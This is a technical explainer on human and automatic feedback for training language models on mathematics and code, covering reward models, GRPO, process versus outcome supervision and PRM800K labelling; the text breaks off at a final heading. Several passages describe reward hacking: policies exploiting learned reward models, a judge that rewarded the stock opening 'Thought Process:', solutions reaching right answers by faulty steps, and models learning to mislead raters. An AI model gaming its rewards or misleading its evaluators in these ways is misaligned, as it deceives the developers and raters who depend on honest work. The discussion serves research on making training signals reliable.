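# Human feedback for mathematical reasoning and code: checking steps, answers and programs

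## How human feedback trains a model, and what is different about mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. No formula measures the quality of an explanation or a piece of advice, so RLHF takes the reward from raters, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, and from a second model that learns to predict their choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from work on Atari games in 2017, through text summarisation, to ChatGPT, whose release made RLHF famous.

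Mathematics and programming are different because a machine can do part of the judging. A word problem has a right answer whatever raters prefer, and anyone can run a program to see what it returns. But a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a proof has no final number to compare. A program that passes its tests can still be very slow, or wrong on inputs nobody tried. Developers still depend on human judgement, or on something that imitates it, to judge reasoning and proofs and to find the faults that tests miss.

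### From samples to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that most later work adapts. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, they started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. They fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts so that it would respond to requests. Four more stages followed this fine-tuning.

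1. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Raters compare them. Ouyang's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs: 6 pairs from four responses, 36 from nine.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number.
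4. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near the model it started from.

The last stage uses a reward model instead of raters because people could never score every response used in training. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

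The raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To test how well reward models predict raters' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Both rates are close to the raters' rate of agreement with each other, but they measure only how well the models match the raters, not whether the raters were right.

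### The formulas, with numbers

The reward model rests on a formula for pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A to prompt *x* the score *r*(*x*, A), and response B the score *r*(*x*, B), then the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Response A computes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Response B mistakes each batch for a single dozen, counts 48 cookies and answers 3. The rater prefers A.

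In an invented example, the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3. The formula turns the difference of 1.2 into a 77% probability that a rater picks A. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Here the rater picked A, so the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been 1.46 and the correction to the model much larger. Training keeps widening the gap between the scores if raters always agree, but if three raters in four prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.1.

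The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 77%. This hardly matters for chat, but it is a limitation for mathematics, because comparing two wrong solutions still produces a winner, and the formula does not show that both are wrong.

The last stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

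where *y* is a response that the policy wrote, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy writes it, and π_ref is the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving.

Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made the policy four times as likely as the starting model to write A, and half as likely to write B. The penalised reward is then 1.5 − 0.2 × ln 4 = 1.22 for A and 0.3 − 0.2 × ln 0.5 = 0.44 for B. A's reward is still higher, so training continues to move probability from B to A, but the gap has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.78. The gap closes once the odds of A over B have grown about 400-fold from their starting value, or 3.3-fold if β is 1.

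Without such a brake, the policy starts to produce text unlike anything the raters compared, and the reward model's scores for that text mean little. Lambert lists what a model produces when optimisation goes wrong: repeated text, sudden changes of language and, most relevant here, mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that leads to a wildly wrong answer.

### What a program can check

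A developer can leave out the reward model when a task has a checkable result. Lambert, whose group coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives two examples. In the first, a model adds up the prime numbers below 20 and puts its answer, 77, in a box. A short script extracts the number, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model writes a function for the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the check runs it on inputs with known outputs. Unlike answer matching, which needs one true answer, this check can accept any number of different programs.

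Both checks ignore much of what makes a solution good. The script would give the same reward for a lucky guess of 77. Lambert's sample Fibonacci function earns the full reward because the three tests stop at *n* = 10. But it calls itself twice at every level, so its running time grows exponentially, and it would take impractically long for *n* = 100. A lookup table containing only the three tested values would also pass.

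People still contribute to these rewards, but they do so before training begins, by writing the reference answer or tests that the program applies to every output. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), makes the same point, that human influence remains in the target attached to each task. An exact match is also harder for a policy to game than a learned score, and Lambert reports that many teams training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty partly for that reason. These teams can be confident only about what the match measures.

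Two harder problem sets, MATH and APPS, recur alongside GSM8K. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high school competition problems in seven subjects. Each problem has a difficulty grade from 1 to 5 and an answer that a program can check by exact match. APPS is a set of algorithmic programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests (34 on average).

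### Judging the answer or judging the steps

Language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning in steps before answering, a format called chain of thought. In an early test by Cobbe and colleagues, a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, and 5.2% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Written steps also give a rater something to judge besides the answer.

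Outcome feedback is based only on the end result, which is the final answer or the test run. Process feedback covers every step, including the last. A third response to the cookie problem, C, adds Beth's 4 batches to the 2 dozen in each batch (4 + 2 = 6) and gives 6 as the number of cookies per person. C gets full marks under outcome feedback because its final answer is correct, but the addition is marked wrong under process feedback.

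Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count cases like C separately from wrong answers, because an answer key can filter out wrong answers but not cases like C. Their measure, trace error, is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among those with a correct final answer.

Either kind of feedback can train a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether solutions ended in the right answer, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. In the versions that Uesato and colleagues built, both give a score after each step, but the ORM estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly, while the PRM estimates the chance that everything so far is correct. After C's addition, an ideal ORM would give a high score and an ideal PRM a low one.

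Labelling data for the ORM takes almost no work once an answer key exists, while the PRM in this experiment needed people to read the steps. Uesato and colleagues justify the extra work on the grounds that reasoning people can understand is valuable. A student, for example, needs the explanation as well as the number. They also hope that, in the longer term, legible reasoning will help people notice when a system gets attractive results by deceptive means, though a set of grade-school problems cannot test this.

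### Choosing among many samples

A reward model is useful even if nobody trains the policy against it. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N solutions and the user keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the samples, so it needs no reward model. Uesato and colleagues credit the idea of majority voting to Wang and colleagues, who called it self-consistency.

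Majority voting and best-of-N can choose different answers. For example, a model might attempt the cookie problem five times. Two attempts give 6, and the reward model puts their chances of being correct at 0.9 and 0.7. The other three give 3, with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Majority voting returns 3 and best-of-N returns 6. Uesato and colleagues mostly used a compromise that adds up the scores for each answer, which here favours 6 by 1.6 to 0.9. With their fine-tuned model and 96 samples per problem, this beat best-of-N by about one percentage point. Any form of voting needs answers that a program can recognise as the same, which rules out proofs because two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

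Cobbe and colleagues found that using a trained scorer to pick from 100 sampled solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Results improved with up to 400 samples and then got worse. They attributed the decline to a wider search finding more wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Sampling enough candidates can therefore exploit a flawed reward model even without training the policy.

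Grade-school math results from 2021 and 2022 are still good evidence about how one kind of feedback compares with another, but not about what current models can do. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a model trained only by fine-tuning would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. A year later Uesato and colleagues reduced the error rate to 12.7% with a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then made large-scale training on verifiable rewards the industry's priority, and Lambert traces today's coding agents back to those reasoning models. By late 2026 the strongest models work on research mathematics and on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

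### Correctness, the rater's judgement and the proxy reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities that are easy to confuse. *R*\* is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the judgment a rater would give, usually under time pressure. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the proxy reward that training actually increases.

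| Task | True correctness | Rater's judgement | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem with a learned reward | Sound steps and the right answer | Which of two solutions a rater prefers | Reward model's score |
| Word problem with an answer key | Sound steps and the right answer | None during training | 1 if the final number matches |
| Program, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues | Passes every APPS test for the problem | A student's decision within ten minutes | 1 if it passes the two simplest tests |

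Wen and colleagues chose the odd-looking proxy in the last row because raters in their pilot study checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The proxy's correlation with the raters' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater's judgements and another's, and higher than the full test suite's 0.49. The raters' judgements therefore matched whether a program passed two easy tests more closely than whether it was correct. Even the full suite is an imperfect measure of correctness, since a program can pass 34 tests and fail the thirty-fifth.

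Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. It can start because the reward model differs from the raters' judgments or because those judgments are wrong. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Scores from the held-out model can therefore show that the policy has begun to exploit quirks of its own reward model, but they can't reveal the raters' errors, because both halves of the data contain them.

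That other gap, between the rater's judgement and the truth, is harder to detect. If raters tend to overlook subtle errors or approve of assertive answers, a reward model that copies them faithfully will do the same, and a policy can gain both reward and human approval without its work improving. An answer key avoids this problem by removing the rater, but it checks only the answer. Yang and colleagues expect direct human judgement to become more expensive as models' reasoning grows longer, and they note that once problems approach or exceed expert difficulty, human judges may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

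## Feedback on the final answer in mathematics, and what it misses

Outcome feedback in mathematics usually comes from a short program like the one that checked the sum of primes, which returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. After converting the answer to a standard form, some programs compare text, some allow a numerical tolerance, and some use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. GSM8K needs only text matching because all its answers are whole numbers. On harder problem sets, the program must also treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

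Developers use these 0s and 1s either as labels for training an ORM or as the reward itself.

### Labels for a reward model

Cobbe and colleagues used answer matching to train the scorer that chose among their 100 samples. They fine-tuned a generator on human-written solutions, then used it to generate 100 solutions to each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. Matching the answers gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions without a rater reading any of them. They then trained the scorer, a separate model called the ORM, to predict the labels.

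Cobbe and colleagues' ORM makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). It learned more slowly than a version that scored only whole solutions, but it ended up more accurate, while the whole-solution version soon began to overfit. They suggest that predicting after every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But they also suspect that the ORM often relied on coarse heuristics, because a small ORM paired with a large generator did much better than a large ORM paired with a small generator.

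They also acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and so are wrongly labeled correct. Response C to the cookie problem adds batches to dozens and still arrives at 6, so it would have the same label in the training data as response A, whose reasoning is sound.

### The match as a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the 0 or 1 goes straight to the policy. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of *G* solutions to the same problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

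$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, commonly takes its baseline from a second network, which Yang and colleagues describe as comparable in size to the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it does not need the second network.

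Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to the cookie problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of those two gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If one of the two is response C, training reinforces its faulty addition as strongly as the sound reasoning in the other. A reward that also required sound steps would give C a 0. The mean would drop to 0.125, the sound solution's advantage would rise to 2.65, and C's would fall to −0.38.

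The formula gives most weight to rare successes. When seven of the eight solutions are right, each correct one gets only 0.38. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, their scores are the same, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common and that some developers filter them out.

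DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used GRPO to train an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. A program checked accuracy by matching boxed answers or running tests, and the format score required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The developers did not use learned reward models for either steps or answers because they had seen policies hack such models.

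Each of the 10,400 updates used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million scored solutions in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the developers added several thousand examples of more conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered accuracy.

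### The 2022 comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues had already measured what a reward for the answer alone does to the steps. Working at DeepMind with GSM8K and a base model of 70 billion parameters, they combined several ways of training a policy:

- **Few-shot prompting.** The base model gets five worked examples in its prompt and no other human-written steps.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. The researchers count this as process feedback because people supplied every step.
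- **Reinforcement learning by expert iteration.** The policy writes 96 candidates, a filter keeps the best, and fine-tuning on those produces the next policy. The filter was the answer key, the ORM's score for a whole solution, or the PRM's score for each next step.

At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem, and either majority voting or a reward model selected one. To estimate trace error, pairs of raters then read solutions with correct final answers for 200 problems per system.

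| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Supervised | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Supervised, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Supervised | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
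| Supervised | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Supervised, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Supervised, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the policy trained only on final answers had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, close to the supervised policy's 22.3%. It used one to four tokens of human-written answer per problem, while a full written solution has hundreds. But its reasoning was worse, with a trace error rate of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the supervised policy.

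One of its solutions is to a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but they also printed five trace errors drawn at random. In one of these, the model works out that a leaking boat took on 1.6 litres of water and then gives 16, which matches the answer key. In another, a rater had marked the solution down for a blank step, but the researchers thought it was correct.

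Raters often disagreed in this way, which is why the ranges in the table are so wide. The low end counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the high end counts it if either did. The supervised policy does better than the outcome-trained one on both counts, so the direction of the difference is fairly credible, but its size is not. On the strict count the gap is 3.1 percentage points, or about six solutions in 200. The raters agreed on whether the whole trace was correct for 87% of solutions, but most traces were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be subtle.

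Using a reward model affected the results more than the choice between outcome and process feedback did. Choosing among samples with the ORM cut the supervised policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and the PRM was only slightly better, at 3.5%. Training the few-shot policy on the ORM's scores instead of the answer key cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any step labels. The best system combined supervised fine-tuning with training on ORM scores. It reached 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier results. The equivalent system with a PRM did about as well.

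None of this visibly carried over to other problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, every system got between 60% and 70% of final answers wrong, with no trend by type of feedback.

### Why the ORM learned to check steps

The ORM was trained only on outcome labels, which mark whether the final answer is correct, yet its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels (77%).

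Part of the gap follows from how the labels work. A solution to the cookie problem might correctly begin with 4 × 2 = 8 dozen and then miscalculate 8 × 12 as 86. The outcome label for the first step is "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong, while the step label is "correct". An ORM given only the first step cannot predict the later error, so it will tend to give the step a good score, in agreement with the step label.

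But the same pattern appeared when Uesato and colleagues looked only at the last step, where there is nothing left to predict. They suspect that recognising sound steps is easier for an ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. The trace error results support this, because they cover only solutions with correct answers, and an ORM that checked only answers could not have reduced the share of these with faulty steps.

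They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. It depends on the written steps making the answer much easier to judge, and on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. Elsewhere, bad conduct can produce good results. Their example is a system that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Even within mathematics, the second condition becomes less reliable as problems get harder.

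### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

*ProcessBench*, a set of annotated solutions from late 2024, shows that when models of that time reached the correct final answer, their steps were more likely to contain an error on harder problems. The share of correct-answer solutions with an error was 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH. It was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which are both collections of olympiad-level problems.

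In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the work of open models and also found more flawed solutions on harder problems. Taking more samples did not remove the flaws, which were especially common under pass@N, where a problem counts as solved if any of N samples has the right answer. The annotators ignored minor slips that did not affect the answer but counted missing steps as errors, so an unexplained jump to the right number was a flaw even if every written line was true.

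For frontier models, the closest measurement comes from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, or 16%. The researchers then examined what each error did:

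- Eight were in exploratory passages, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the conclusion.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but it argued this by saying that the amplitude, a different quantity, falls.

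*ReasoningFlow* (2026) similarly finds that most errors in the long traces of reasoning models play no part in deriving the final answer. For some models, the rate of such unused errors was higher on multiple-choice questions, because a model that has gone wrong can still arrive at one of the few options.

How bad outcome feedback looks therefore depends on which errors count. Perfect answer matching would accept all 154 solutions with correct physics answers. Of these, 84% are sound if any false step disqualifies a solution, and 99% are sound if only errors that undermine the argument do. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who only needs the answer, but anyone who reuses an intermediate result has reason to care about the other errors too.

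### Adding a check on the reasoning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested whether rewarding sound reasoning as well as the answer improves training. PRIME is a benchmark for verifiers on college-level mathematics, science and engineering, and is unrelated to a training method of the same name. In a preliminary study with 2,500 prompts, human annotators found that 16.98% of responses were "lucky guesses", with a correct answer but a flawed derivation. In the paper's example, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*, and gets 4π, which is also the area.

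Their reward multiplies two judgements, each either 0 or 1:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reasoning sound and consistent with the answer}]$$

An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, made both judgements. In the comparison runs it judged only the answer. After 300 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.70% over seven benchmarks with the combined reward and 37.12% with the answer-only reward. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 47.07% against 43.15%, although its score on one benchmark, SuperGPQA, fell from 41.26% to 31.60%.

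This is a stronger result for process feedback than the 2022 experiment, where answer-only training reached similar final-answer error. A plausible reason is that lucky guesses are more common on harder problems, so rewarding them does more damage. But all seven benchmarks score final answers, so the gains show that penalising flawed derivations helped the models get more answers right, not that their reasoning became sounder. Testing that would require measuring trace error, as the earlier work did.

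The policies were also versions of Qwen, a family of models that has given odd results in this kind of experiment. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases. PRIME used newer Qwen models and compared two rewards on the same model. Any memorised problems should raise both scores, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute scores.

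The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, caught only 45.92% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark, and CompassVerifier, a model built for checking answers, caught 4.66%. The first figure overstates GPT-OSS-120B's weakness, because the benchmark includes only solutions on which that model had given inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts. Better judges still produced better policies. Across five verifiers, accuracy on PRIME closely predicted the trained models' average scores.

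Giving a judge the reference answer, as PRIME does, may not help it find correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When given the answer, the models flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. For solutions with a correct final answer but a faulty step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The models had been told that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

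### When the match itself is wrong

In PRIME's circle example, a rule-based checker gave the flawed solution a 0, but only because it did not recognise the model's "4pi" as 4π. Such checkers usually fail by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers they accept are correct, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these wrongful rejections to natural language in either the response or the reference answer. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers.

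Gupta and Joshi use a simple formula to show how much these mistakes weaken the reward. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so *J*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.50. In theory, a policy still learns as long as *J* is positive, but more slowly. In one experiment with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B,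 however, collapsed with 30% flipped.

Checker errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which a language-model judge tended to approve of stock openings, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger, while model-based checkers are more accurate on fixed test sets but easier to hack in training.

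One compromise is to use a model only to recheck answers that the rules have rejected, as *TinyV* does with a small model. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step, but note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

A better checker cannot help if the reference answer is wrong, because it will give a policy 0 for solving the problem and 1 for repeating the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective.

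A wrong answer key can also lead judges to accept faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges faulty solutions with wrong answers and presented those answers as certified correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. They often passed solutions in which they had identified the exact wrong step when judging without a key.

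## How people label the steps of a solution

A solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so a developer who wants sound reasoning needs labels for the steps themselves. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced PRM800K, the best-known collection of such labels. To create it, people judged a model's solutions to MATH problems line by line. *ProcessBench* credits PRM800K with much of the later interest in process reward models (PRMs). OpenAI argued, among other things, that feedback on steps trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The raters followed detailed instructions, which affected what they endorsed.

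### The three labels

A positive step ("Great" in the instructions) is correct, fits what came before and is something a smart person might try. It does not have to lead to a solution, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from a sensible approach that fails. A neutral step ("Okay") is correct but adds nothing. It might repeat the problem, comment on its difficulty, or keep listing powers of 2 long after the pattern in their last digits is clear. A negative step ("Bad") might contain a false statement, gibberish or an obvious dead end.

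Raters could also label a step negative because it was hard to check. The instructions gave them about 30 seconds per step, with a calculator or a quick search for a theorem if necessary, and told them to reject any step that needed pencil and paper. A negative label in PRM800K therefore doesn't always mean the step is false. A reward model trained on these labels may give low scores to terse but valid reasoning, which suits a developer who wants readable solutions better than one who only wants correct ones.

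One example in the instructions is a solution to the equation *x*² + *x* = 0:

1. The equation is equivalent to *x*(*x* + 1) = 0. *Positive.*
2. Where *x* is not 0, dividing by *x* gives *x* + 1 = 0. *Positive, because it is true, or neutral, because it leaves the reader wondering about x = 0.*
3. Answer: *x* = −1. *Negative, because the solution never deals with x = 0, which also satisfies the equation.*

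OpenAI told raters to use their own judgement in borderline cases like line 2 and not to worry about being completely systematic. Raters could also mark a step "Unsure", but only sparingly. Anyone who trains on the data has to decide how to count the neutral steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), for example, treats them as free of errors, so either label for line 2 has the same effect there.

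Raters saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. The answer lets a rater judge the last line immediately, and it shows in advance that a solution with a different answer must contain a mistake. A worked solution would help more, but it can also bias raters towards one method. Uesato and colleagues saw this when they gave raters reference solutions and asked them to correct each faulty step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference even though the model was following a different, valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether raters agreed on corrections, and they dropped the task.

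### Stopping at the first wrong step

In one PRM800K record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's solution has 16 steps. The rater marked the first two neutral, since they only restate the problem and propose factoring both numbers. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the rater marked it negative. The rater also labelled four alternative versions of that step, and then stopped. The other 13 steps have no labels, although several are right.

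OpenAI gave two reasons for stopping the labels at the first mistake. The first was to keep its comparison of process and outcome feedback simple. Both kinds of feedback show that the steps of a correct solution are right and that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process feedback adds only the mistake's location. Labels on later steps would have given process feedback a bigger advantage in information. The second reason was to limit the labelers' work. Without an answer to check against, a person can only judge a whole solution by looking for its first mistake, so marking the location takes little extra effort.

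Stopping also avoids an awkward question about how to judge valid algebra that starts from a wrong number. Other projects have answered it in different ways. Uesato and colleagues label every step after the first mistake as incorrect, because their label means that everything so far is correct. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label every step of solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted a later step as wrong only if it contained a mistake of its own or depended on an earlier one. These rules give the greatest-common-factor solution quite different labels:

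| Step | Stop at the first error | Count every later step as wrong | Count only dependent steps as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Proposes factoring both numbers | Neutral | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ | Negative | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 8. Finds that 2 divides 20! exactly 18 times | No label | Incorrect | Correct |
| 16. Answers 320,000 | No label | Incorrect | Incorrect |

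Step 8 is true and unrelated to the earlier mistake. A reward model trained on the labels in the third column must learn to give it a low score anyway, while one trained on PRM800K gets no label for it. "Step-level accuracy" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### The size of PRM800K and the checks on its raters

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After it removed the solutions used for quality control and those that raters could not finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. The researchers also moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into the training set to have more to train on. The remaining 500 test problems became MATH-500.

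Raters worked in two phases. In the first, they often labelled several alternatives for the same step, and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. In the second, they checked a complete model-written solution up to its first mistake. They then scored how far the solution had got, judged model-written explanations of the mistake (or wrote a better one) and rated possible next steps. Before each round of the second phase, OpenAI used its best PRM so far to choose the solutions. OpenAI mostly chose wrong ones, so only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end in the correct answer.

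Before joining the second phase, candidates labelled 30 screening questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round, the researchers gave every rater some solutions they had already labelled themselves, so that they could keep checking the raters without announcing it.

Uesato and colleagues had given their raters a simpler task a year earlier. The raters saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake". A step had a major mistake if it contained a false statement or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. There was no neutral label, so raters did not mark steps that were merely redundant.

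To pass DeepMind's screening, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed, and only 21 of 91 did so. Two raters labelled each solution in a 20% sample of the training problems. The researchers dropped four raters who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, after checking the disputed cases and finding that these raters had typically made the errors. They also removed problems that raters had flagged as ambiguous. This cleaning removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, roughly one-eightieth of PRM800K. The researchers considered this too little to train a PRM from scratch, so they started from the weights of their ORM.

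### Choosing which solutions people see

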